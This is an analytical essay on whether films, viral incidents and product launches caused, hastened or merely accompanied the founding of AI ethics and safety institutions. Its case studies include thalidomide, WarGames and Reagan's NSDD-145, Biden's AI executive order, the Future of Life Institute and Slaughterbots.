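# Films, viral incidents and product launches in the founding of AI ethics and safety institutions

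## Policy windows, and how to tell a cause from a coincidence

Since the mid-2010s, companies, governments and universities have set up ethics boards, research centres and testing bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), and legislators have begun to pass laws on it. Many of these steps came soon after a film, an embarrassing failure that spread online, or a product launch. For example, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, leading AI companies had made voluntary public commitments at the White House, which were not legally binding in themselves, and the British government had founded an AI safety institute to test advanced AI models and study their risks.

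A sequence like this doesn't show whether the event caused the institution to be founded, sped up something people were already preparing, or merely happened at around the same time. Nor does it show whether the institution constrained anyone. Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethics statements or boards that they think serve to improve a company's image or avert regulation without changing its conduct. Political scientists have studied such questions for decades, mostly by looking at oil spills, plane crashes and other disasters.

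### Three streams and a window

The best-known account of policy windows comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on US health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. His multiple streams framework starts from the observation that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop independently.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem that needs action. Statistics, complaints about an existing programme, or a focusing event (a sudden, widely noticed event that draws attention to a problem) may persuade them. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and lobbyists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants one. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), a study of 63 US government documents on AI, lists feasibility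 and fit with prevailing values among the criteria that decide which proposals survive. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

A policy window is a short period in which the three streams meet and a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. Usually someone has to bring them together. Kingdon calls this person or group a policy entrepreneur, who keeps a proposal ready and presses for it when the window opens. The entrepreneur presents the event as a failure of existing policy, then argues that the proposal would have prevented it or limited the damage. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, adds that both sides know the time is short, so supporters of change hurry while opponents try to delay until people start to notice the costs.

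On this view, an event rarely changes policy unless there is a proposal to attach to it. The USA Patriot Act passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Birkland points out that conservatives had sought much of its content for years. Congress also tends to pass what it can. After the 1999 Columbine school shooting, Americans argued about guns, video games and parenting, but the resulting federal laws mainly concerned harsher penalties and money for school security. Sometimes the event comes after the change it is credited with causing. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that civilian nuclear power was effectively no longer an option in the United States by 1974, five years before the accident at the Three Mile Island power plant that many believe ended the building of nuclear plants there.

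### Why films and launches are awkward cases

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to mean a disaster, a powerful symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that he could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, restates his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of harm, mainly to a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

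The definition is so strict that DeLeo and colleagues judged even the COVID-19 pandemic to fall outside it, because the pandemic unfolded slowly, experts had expected something like it, and it had no geographical limits. A film fits even less well. The studio announces it months ahead, it harms nobody, it isn't tied to a particular place, and a senator may see it a year after everyone else or not at all. A product launch may surprise the public, but the company picks the day, and AI companies launch products too often for any one launch to count as rare. Birkland also excludes events that major players can plan to their own advantage, such as protest rallies, and this plainly rules out launches. A chatbot that starts insulting its users in public comes closer to meeting the definition.

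Kingdon's looser usage allows for films, either as symbols or as something a president happened to watch. But he expected symbols to matter less than disasters. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine when people were already worried about it. He thought such symbols reinforced changes already under way and seldom started them. If he was right, films should more often speed up the founding of an institution than cause it.

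Any single event is also unlikely to have much effect. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which policy windows tended to open as experience of a problem accumulated, rather than after one-off disasters.

### Fading attention and the problem of base rates

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and fades. At first, only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event or series of events brings the problem to public notice, and people become confident that society can solve it. They gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and would take something away from large groups who benefit from the status quo. Some grow discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and a newer issue draws attention away. The old one then gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.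 Downs expected this course for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and offer no continuing drama.

Downs wrote that the programmes and agencies governments create at the peak of attention "almost always persist" after it fades. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his ideas against 2,071 foundings, replacements and closures of US federal bodies between March 1933 and July 1982. In five policy areas where comparison was possible, organisational activity after the peak decade was on average 66 percent above the level before it, which supports Downs. But the paper also found that governments typically replaced the original bodies with new ones aimed at similar problems, so an issue can persist in government without its first institution surviving.

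Peters and Hogwood's counts can also be used to estimate how often a founding would follow an event by coincidence. They recorded 786 new federal bodies in about 49 years, or roughly 16 a year. If foundings occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance that at least one follows within *t* years of an arbitrary date is 1 − e^(−*rt*). With *r* = 16, the chance of a founding within a month after any date is nearly three in four. Even within a single subject, a coincidence is likely over a longer period. In health, they counted 15 new bodies from 1970 to mid-1982, about 1.2 a year, which gives a 70 percent chance of a founding within a year after an arbitrary date.

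These figures are only rough because real foundings come in clusters. But when institutions are founded often, one would probably follow an event even if the event had no effect. Films, launches and online scandals about AI are also frequent, so anyone who starts from an institution and looks backwards will find a vivid event just before it.

### Tests for cause and for durability

What was happening before the event gives better evidence. If a draft or a budget for the institution already existed, the event cannot have created it, though it may have changed it. Participants' testimony also helps, especially when they gain nothing by crediting the event. The case for any one event is weaker if others happened in the same weeks. It is also weaker if people took similar action in places the event did not reach, because something else must have prompted them.

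The answers sort events into three roles. An event created an institution if no preparations were under way before it. It hastened the institution if it sped up or changed preparations already under way, and it accompanied the institution if the two only coincided.

Whether an institution amounts to a durable commitment is a separate question. A durable commitment needs staff or legal force, so that someone has the job or duty of carrying it out. Outsiders must be able to check whether it is kept, and breaking it must have consequences. It must also survive changes in leadership and in public attention, which on Downs's account is bound to shift. A company's statement of principles may be sincere and still meet none of these conditions.

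### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal sold from the late 1950s. Doctors in dozens of countries recommended it for morning sickness, and it caused birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the drug because she found the safety data inadequate, and the United States largely escaped the harm. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) counts 17 American cases and more than 2,500 in Germany. Yet in October 1962 Congress passed a sweeping drug law, the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which is usually attributed to thalidomide.

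The bill predated the scandal, and Senator Estes Kefauver's hearings on the drug industry began earlier still, in 1959. He was concerned about high prices and extravagant advertising claims, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. He introduced his main bill in April 1961, with controversial clauses on drug patents that he hoped would lower prices.

Wilbur Cohen, who managed health legislation for the Kennedy administration, described the bill's progress in an oral history, the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974). He recalled that the patent question was at first "problem number 37" on a list headed by schools and Medicare. By April 1962 a Senate subcommittee had cut most of the patent clauses. Cohen then worked out further amendments with a lawyer for the drug companies and a counsel for the Republican senators who opposed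 the bill. Kefauver was not invited to the 8 June meeting, and he denounced it on the Senate floor as a "secret meeting". According to Cohen's interviewer, the historian Richard McFadyen, everybody was saying by the summer that the bill would die.

The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz announced his suspicions about thalidomide in November 1961, and by March 1962 many countries had banned it. The American outcry came only in July. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* attributes the timing to Kefauver, who alerted the press to revive his bill. Americans then learned that the company seeking approval had handed out more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who had given them to some 20,000 patients. On 3 August, in his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Kennedy (1962) sent amendments to strengthen the bill. Both houses passed the final version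 unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

Kefauver was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense. He helped decide when the disaster became news in the United States, though he did not cause it. When an advocate can time an event, the event and the institution that follows are partly products of the same campaign, so their order makes the event's own effect look larger than it was.

The witnesses largely agree that thalidomide mattered. TIME's *New Drug Law* (1962), written within days of the signing, credited national shock rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. McFadyen thought there would probably have been no law without the tragedy. Cohen accepted that it was the culminating point, but told McFadyen that Congress could have responded with a bill saying "We're against thalidomide", and that the earlier negotiations gave the law its content. Cohen was speaking eleven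 years later and had conducted many of those negotiations, so he had some reason to rate them highly. But the law's content supports his view. Its most important new rule required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, and the effectiveness rule instead addressed the complaints about advertising that Kefauver had been airing since 1959.

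Kennedy's backing was a rival influence, but the bill had stalled even after he sent Congress a message on consumer protection in March 1962 and urged the committee to act in April. Comparing countries is harder, because the news of thalidomide reached nearly all of them. Britain, where the drug had been on sale, responded by founding a Committee on the Safety of Drugs and a "yellow card" system for reporting side effects, as *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)* recounts. The same disaster led to different institutions in the two countries, as one would expect if much depended on the proposals and institutions each already had.

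So thalidomide hastened the law, but it did not cause the loss of the patent clauses, which the subcommittee had cut months before the outcry. This is easy to miss because *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, says in quick succession that a revised bill passed because of thalidomide and that most of the price provisions had gone. The requirement that thalidomide most plausibly created, reported by TIME, was that animal tests before human trials include pregnant animals. The FDA also describes provisions that its staff drafted specifically to prevent another such disaster, but Cohen remembered the August amendments as the remainder of packages that he and his colleagues had worked on earlier.

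The law easily meets the tests of durability. It gave the FDA, an existing agency with its own staff, the power to keep a drug off the market until the agency approved it. Inspectors had to visit drug plants at least every two years, and the FDA could order an unsafe or ineffective drug withdrawn. Cohen noted in 1973 that the government won when companies challenged the manufacturing rules in court. Half a century after the signing, the FDA still worked within the same framework.

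None of that makes it a good law. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single-drug products a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and objects that its rules have lasted. It argues that they made animal testing the standard for safety, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the animals laboratories use most.

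## What White House participants said two films did

Kingdon expected symbols to strengthen changes already under way more often than to start them. People around US presidents Ronald Reagan and Joe Biden have linked a film to a later decision each president made about computers, so the two cases offer a test of Kingdon's view. Reagan watched *WarGames* in June 1983 and signed a directive on computer security fifteen months later. Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* in 2023 and signed an executive order on AI that October.

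### From Camp David to a presidential directive

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into the main computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He thinks he has found a new computer game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw the film at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Lawrence Lasker, one of its two screenwriters, arranged the screening. He recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that the Reagans had often come to his parents' dinner parties, so he telephoned Nancy Reagan's office.

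The usual account of what followed comes from *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met his national security staff, three cabinet secretaries and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new nuclear missile and arms talks. He put down his index cards, told them the plot of the film, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey promised to look into it, and a week later he told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". In Kaplan's account, the question led to memos, studies and working groups, and eventually to National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984.

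Vessey could answer within a week because other people had been working on the question for years. His staff passed it to Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham had once worked there. Some NSA analysts had already realised that the Soviet Union could do to American communications whatever they were doing to Soviet ones. The agency had set up a Computer Security Center towards the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency. But not everyone there wanted to fix security flaws, since the NSA used the same flaws to spy on other countries.

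An even earlier warning came from Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an Air Force-funded think tank. In April 1967 he argued in a conference paper that once many people could use a computer from a distance, an intruder who got into one part of a network could move through the rest. Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, consulted Ware for the film in 1980, asking whether a hacker could reach a military computer by telephone. He told them that some officers left a port open so they could work from home at weekends.

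Kaplan (2016) adds, in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, that Ware sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's. So the warning in the film and the answer to Reagan's question came from the same small circle of experts. But the writers went to Ware for technical advice and he gave it, so this wasn't a campaign like Kefauver's.

### Who wrote NSDD-145

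Kaplan calls Latham the directive's main author. Declassified papers show that more people were involved and that the path from Reagan's question to the signature was less direct. One is an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a CIA cover note dated 7 September. According to the note, Ken deGraffenreid, a National Security Council staff member, had convened a small group to rewrite PD-24, Carter's 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, nearly twelve weeks after Reagan's question to Vessey, and discussed a draft that the NSA had prepared. Neither the note nor the early draft mentions the film.

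The directive therefore revised an existing policy, mainly by extending it from telecommunications to computers. Other agencies disliked this extension. In the CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, officials complained that the proposal covered even word processors. They also thought the attorney general should examine whether a military agency could lawfully pursue some of the proposal's goals.

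For a while the objectors won, and the CIA's deputy director got the drafters to leave out computer security altogether, according to papers from the CIA (1983) that run into February 1984. Then, on 6 February, CIA staff heard that the NSA had written a new draft containing "all the things we were against in the earlier version". In April the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency urged the defense secretary not to agree to a supposedly final text, according to a memorandum in the CIA archive.

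The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later interviewed some of those involved. Warren Reed (1985), in *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145 on Civil Agencies*, told a House subcommittee on the GAO's behalf that they had faced "an uphill struggle" to get the directive issued.

The NSA seems to have driven the process more than Reagan's alarm about hackers did, which would make it the policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's terms. It wrote drafts that put its own director in charge, and when it lost one argument it made another. Officials also dropped computers from the draft for several months, which they probably would not have done if they had believed that Reagan was waiting for a policy on computers.

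The policy also reflects concerns absent from *WarGames*, in which the intruder is an American schoolboy. A later draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, provided for guidance on property purchases by foreigners that might threaten American communications. According to Kaplan, Soviet agents had been setting up listening posts around Washington and New York.

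The film may well have hastened NSDD-145, as Kaplan's account implies, but it did not create the directive. PD-24, the Computer Security Center and Ware's warnings all came before the film, and in 1982 the GAO recommended clearer rules on when agencies must protect sensitive information as strictly as classified information. DeGraffenreid's group began work less than three months after Reagan's question, which is consistent with the film having had an effect, but the timing fits another event of that summer at least as well.

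### The 414s and the laws against hacking

The 414s were a group of young computer enthusiasts in Milwaukee who took their name from the local area code. They broke into dozens of computer systems, including one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The break-ins began before *WarGames* opened but became national news in August 1983, after the film had given the public a picture of a teenage hacker. They match Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better than the film does, because they came as a surprise and had real victims.

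DeGraffenreid's group first met only weeks after that news. Judging by the timing alone, either the 414s or the film could have prompted the directive. The only support for the film over the 414s is Kaplan's reconstruction, in which Vessey passes the question to Latham, who later drafts the policy.

In Congress the two influences are even harder to separate. A subcommittee of the House Committee on Science and Technology, led by Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, held hearings on computer security on 26 September and 17 and 24 October 1983. Neal Patrick, one of the 414s, testified on the first day. In his introduction to the subcommittee's report, *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), Glickman wrote of "hackers who have outwitted large corporations and government agencies", which refers to real intrusions, not to a film. The subcommittee found that the greatest threat came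 from people with authorised access, and complained that the media consistently focused on outsiders.

Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that legislative committees watched clips from *WarGames* in key hearings on anti-hacking bills, and that the film was part of the debate as a realistic picture of the threat. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) also mentions the clips, but it seems to be an article Bankston mentions having written, so the two accounts amount to one source.

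Showing a clip is better evidence that the film helped legislators explain the problem than that it made them want to legislate. Legislators were already considering computer crime laws. Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal bill in 1977, and Florida had passed a state law in 1978. Congress passed the first federal provisions against hacking in 1984, as part of a large crime bill, and expanded them in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The film and the 414s probably hastened these federal laws, because the film supplied a scene that everybody could follow and the 414s made it harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

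### What Congress cut back and what it kept

NSDD-145 soon drew criticism. Its stated aims were to secure government systems that handled classified or other sensitive national security information, and to offer help in protecting some private information. Kaplan describes it more broadly, as putting the NSA in charge of every computer in the country. Nobody had defined "sensitive", and Warren Reed pointed out that the word might cover flight safety records or the Federal Reserve's information on monetary policy. He also noted that ten of the 22 members of the directive's main committee came from defence agencies, and that the military traditionally stayed out of civilian agencies' work.

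This committee did form, contrary to MEL Magazine's report that privacy concerns prevented it. Reed described its membership in June 1985. In October 1986 its parent body, the Systems Security Steering Group, issued a policy on the kind of information that worried him, the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* (1986).

Kaplan credits Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and civil libertarian, with the law that stopped the NSA. Glickman also had a large part in it. The House science committee unanimously approved his version of the bill in June 1986, according to the CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* (1986). The administration resisted. According to one CIA memorandum, the main objection was that the bill "overturns NSDD-145". Latham testified on the successor bill in February 1987, according to the index in govinfo's *Computer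 Security Act*.

The Computer Security Act of 1987 made a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, responsible for setting security standards for sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers. The bureau's authority did not cover classified systems or many military ones. In July 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a revised version of the directive, National Security Directive 42, which the National Security Council (1992) later released in part. Hansche explains that it set up another interagency committee to make policy for national security systems.

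Meanwhile, in Kaplan's account, the subject disappeared from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When real intrusions revived it under Bill Clinton, the officials in charge did not remember NSDD-145, if they had ever heard of it. The programme had continued after the attention that helped to start it was gone, as Downs would have expected.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has lasted best and remains the main federal law against hacking. It meets most of the tests of a durable commitment, since it imposes criminal penalties, prosecutors enforce it in open court, and it doesn't depend on a president's interest. Yet it deals with only half of the problem in the film. It mainly targets people who break in, while Ware complained that the military and its contractors built networks without securing them.

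### Mission: Impossible and Biden's order on AI

The second anecdote, about *Dead Reckoning*, has a much shorter history. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. On the morning of the signing, the Associated Press published *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which drew on an interview with Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff. Reed had watched the film with Biden at Camp David one weekend. Its villain is a rogue AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine early on.

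Reed told the reporters that even if Biden had not been worried about AI beforehand, the film would have given him "plenty more to worry about".

The words "plenty more" imply that Biden was already worried and that the film added to his worries. Reed did not tell the reporters that the film led to the order or to any change in its text. Two days later, Hagy and Jones (2023) turned his remark into a headline, *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden’s new order*. They quoted the same words and wrote that the film had "helped inspire" Biden to sign. Further down, they acknowledged that the order was months in the making and that it was unclear when he had seen the film, which premiered on 12 July.

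The preparations are easier to date than the screening. These are the main ones that journalists reported at the time:

- In April, Biden received a lesson in AI that included a demonstration of ChatGPT, fake pictures of himself and his dog Commander, and deepfake videos of himself, according to Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*.
- In the first half of the year, the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google met officials in Washington to discuss risks and safeguards.
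- In June, Biden talked about AI with Barack Obama over lunch. The same month he met civil society advocates in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed.
- On 21 July, nine days after the premiere, Biden announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies.
- During the months before the drafting, his science advisory council devoted two meetings to AI, and his cabinet discussed it at two of its own.
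- On 26 October, he and his aides went through the order in a meeting that they had planned for 30 minutes and that lasted 70.

Biden very probably took several of these steps before he saw the film, since they came before its premiere. Nobody has named a provision of the order that came from *Dead Reckoning*, and the Associated Press article traces one part of it to something else Biden had seen or heard. Boak and O'Brien report that the possibility of fake images and sounds led him to give priority to labelling AI-generated material. Bruce Reed said that one of the things that had alarmed the president was voice cloning, which can imitate a person from three seconds of speech.

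Other participants credited other influences. Aides told Landers and Barr that Obama had helped to draft the policy, and the White House chief of staff, Jeff Zients, called Obama's advice "critical". Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing the White House to address harms that AI was already causing. Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media, and he did not want to repeat the mistake.

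Governments with no connection to the Camp David screening were also acting on AI. The European Union had been working on its AI rules for more than two years, China had already issued some, and Britain was about to hold a summit on AI safety. The film may have made Biden more anxious or more impatient, but this evidence suggests that an order was coming anyway.

### How far to trust the anecdotes

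Of the two films, *WarGames* has the stronger evidence of influencing policy. The War Zone's *War Games The Film That Inspired Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously Turns 36 Today* links to the Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched, so the date of the screening does not depend on anyone's memory. Reagan brought up the film at a meeting with many witnesses, and the journalist Lou Cannon described the scene in a 1991 biography, long before Kaplan's book. In Kaplan's version, Reagan then asked a specific question, a general passed it on, and the official who answered it went on to write the policy. Bruce Reed's remark about Biden includes no such steps.

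The evidence is weakest for the link between the question and the directive. Many articles repeat the story, which makes it look better attested than it is, because later writers rely on Kaplan for this link. He published more than thirty years after the events and says he drew on interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library. MEL Magazine reprints passages from his book, and New America cites it. Kalat also cites it in *Nervous System*, but writes that the White House "quickly drafted" the directive, which took fifteen months.

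People who watched the film with Reagan remember its effect differently. Mark Weinberg, who was in the room on 4 June as an assistant press secretary, told MEL Magazine that Nancy Reagan was the first to ask whether a computer fault could really come close to causing a nuclear war. The president's doctor replied that he had done it himself, but he was talking about a scene in which the hero uses the ring top from a drink can to get a payphone to work.

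Weinberg thought *WarGames* reinforced Reagan's existing wish to rid the world of nuclear weapons. He rejected the idea that films had shaped Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union or nuclear arms, and said that the president watched them mainly for entertainment. A 2018 article in The Washington Times, by someone who had watched hundreds of films with Reagan, describes *WarGames* as the only one the writer knew to have affected his thinking. But the article is also about nuclear weapons, and recommends the film to Trump before his meeting with the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. These recollections support the claim that the film stayed with Reagan, but offer little evidence that it left him worried about computer security in particular.

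Most of the people who told these stories also had some reason to like them. Lasker co-wrote the film. Kaplan opens his book with the Camp David screening, which makes a strong start. Bruce Reed was speaking to reporters as the White House presented its order, and his anecdote showed a president who took the subject seriously even on his weekends off. This doesn't mean that they made anything up, but people will repeat a story about a Hollywood thriller changing national policy more than one about an interagency group revising a telecommunications directive.

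Reagan also watched hundreds of films at Camp David and signed hundreds of directives, so a few were bound to share a subject by chance. His question to Vessey makes the *WarGames* match more than a coincidence, but the case would be much stronger with a document from the summer of 1983 connecting that question to deGraffenreid's group. The CIA's cover note describes the group's purpose only as rewriting the 1977 policy.

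## How campaigners have used films and timed them

Senator Kefauver helped decide when Americans heard about thalidomide, because he needed the news to help pass his drug bill. AI campaigners have had similar reasons to care about the timing of films. Some have tied an argument to a film that was already due to open, and others have made a film for a particular meeting.

### *Transcendence* and the Future of Life Institute

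*Transcendence*, a thriller about an AI researcher whose mind survives inside a computer, opened in American cinemas on 18 April 2014. The next day the Huffington Post published "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Independent, a British newspaper, ran a version of the article on 1 May under a headline that named the film.

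The article has little to do with the film's plot. It mentions the film at the start to warn readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. It then discusses weapons that choose their own targets, job losses, and machines that might redesign themselves until they far surpass people. It complains that hardly anyone is doing serious research on the problem outside a few small non-profit institutes, and it names four.

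One of the four was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had founded that March with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and three others. It launched publicly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 May, with Wilczek on the panel. The film and then the article came out between the founding and the launch. The film accompanied the institute's founding but did not cause it. The studio had been advertising *Transcendence* since December, and the founders may well have seen a trailer, but Tallinn had already helped to found another of the four, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in 2012, and the other two were older still.

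*Transcendence* did give editors a reason to print the article that week, but even this help was probably modest, since the film did badly at the box office and many newspapers reported the warning as Hawking's alone. Elon Musk funded the institute's first big grant programme with a gift of $10 million in January 2015. By then the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about the same dangers, and Musk had publicly recommended it. The book is more likely to have influenced the gift than the film, which had left cinemas months earlier.

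### Who brought the Terminator to Geneva

The article also mentioned calls for a treaty against autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) led by Human Rights Watch, had launched in April 2013 to seek one. Its name sounds like a film title, and critics accused it of exploiting fears from Hollywood films.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, examined that accusation in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* (2016). She thought scholars often asserted a link between popular culture and world politics but rarely tested it by observation. She interviewed leading campaigners in depth and attended key campaign events as a participant observer. Campaigners had an interest in telling her that they had avoided hype, but she could check for herself who mentioned *Terminator* in a meeting.

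She had set out the theoretical problem in Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013). There she took up four kinds of effect that the scholars Daniel Nexon and Iver Neumann attribute to popular culture:

- A determining effect occurs when decision-makers know so little about an issue that fiction fills the gap.
- An informing effect is more diffuse, and consists of general knowledge that people bring to politics from fiction.
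- An enabling effect occurs when a story supplies metaphors that make a policy more appealing.
- A naturalising effect occurs when a story resembles a political claim closely enough to prepare people to accept it.

Carpenter doubted that researchers could always tell the last three apart. She suggested looking for an informing effect in how someone frames an argument, and for an enabling effect in whether the argument persuades an audience. She also asked how a determining effect differed from an ordinary cause. If officials adopt a policy because of something they "learned" from a film, the film caused the policy. The story of Reagan and *WarGames* comes close to this, except that Reagan checked the plot with his general.

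Her finding is clearest in *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), which she wrote after watching the first United Nations experts' meeting on autonomous weapons, in Geneva that May. Delegates from 87 countries spoke. No campaigner mentioned *Terminator* or *RoboCop* on the floor. The speakers who did either defended the weapons or wanted to make the campaigners look hysterical. One expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" rather than demonise the weapons. Reporters made most of the other references to the films. The Wall Street Journal announced "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" and printed a still from *RoboCop*.

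Journalists had been using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* in stories about military robots since at least 2007, long before disarmament NGOs took up the issue. Scientists and philosophers formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, and its co-founder Noel Sharkey argued that robots could not tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. When the committee asked the NGOs for help, they refused because they feared people would think the subject was science fiction. The first NGO statement on the weapons still included a sentence denying that it was.

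If Carpenter is right, the films delayed this institution. Such a delay is easy to miss when looking for films that came before foundings, because it leaves no event to notice. Her evidence is partly campaigners' recollections, but the defensive sentence in the early statement supports them.

After the campaign began, its members adopted the label "killer robots" because it was going to stick anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the tactic with a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". Campaigners used the phrase in press releases and then moved quickly to technical and legal points. They used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" with diplomats. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

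The campaigners were willing to use films when they came along. Carpenter's 2016 study cites two posts from 2014 by Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator. Wareham published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" in February, the month a remake of *RoboCop* opened, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" on 7 May, less than a week before the Geneva meeting. In January 2013 Tom Malinowski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, had posted a satirical *Terminator* video during a legal debate about the weapons, though Carpenter stresses that he did so in a personal capacity. But the campaigners had not needed a film to start, and Carpenter found no sign in a survey of Americans that *Terminator* had produced the public's dislike of such weapons.

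### A film made for a meeting

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute made its own film, *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute or so production with Stuart Russell. It begins as an imitation product launch, in which a man on a stage shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. In the news reports that follow, swarms of these drones kill members of Congress and then students who had shared a political video. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the film only combines technologies that already exist.

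The institute put *Slaughterbots* online that November, as a group of governmental experts held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed the film at an event there the same week. The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states had decided in December 2016, after three years of informal meetings, to set up the group. That was eleven months before the film came out, so in this case the meeting explains the film's date.

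The institute timed a sequel the same way four years later, releasing it on 30 November 2021, two weeks before a review conference at which the treaty's members would decide what to do next. They agreed to little more than further talks.

In 2019 the member states in the talks adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm among other things that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. No one can enforce these principles. The members decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a binding treaty. Russia and the United States were among those that opposed negotiating one. In 2023 the members asked the expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement for the review conference of November 2026, without settling whether it would be binding.

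Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later, by 166 to 3. Neither resolution prohibits anything. At the end of 2025, eight years after *Slaughterbots*, the talks had produced principles but still no binding rule.

No step in this sequence clearly depended on the film. By 2023, diplomats could also watch real drones at work in Ukraine. *Slaughterbots* gave the campaigners a vivid example to show people, which fits Nexon and Neumann's idea of an enabling effect, but it could not overcome the consensus rule.

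Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, was also worried about them, but he objected to the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that December. He argued that governments were not mass-producing drones to massacre civilians, that defences would appear, and that a treaty would not stop terrorists from building crude versions. Russell and three colleagues from the institute replied that a ban would stop arms manufacturers from producing the weapons in bulk, so terrorists could not buy them by the thousand. Because the film is fiction, it can't be used to settle their disagreement about what a ban could achieve.

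### *The AI Doc* and the "kill switch" bill

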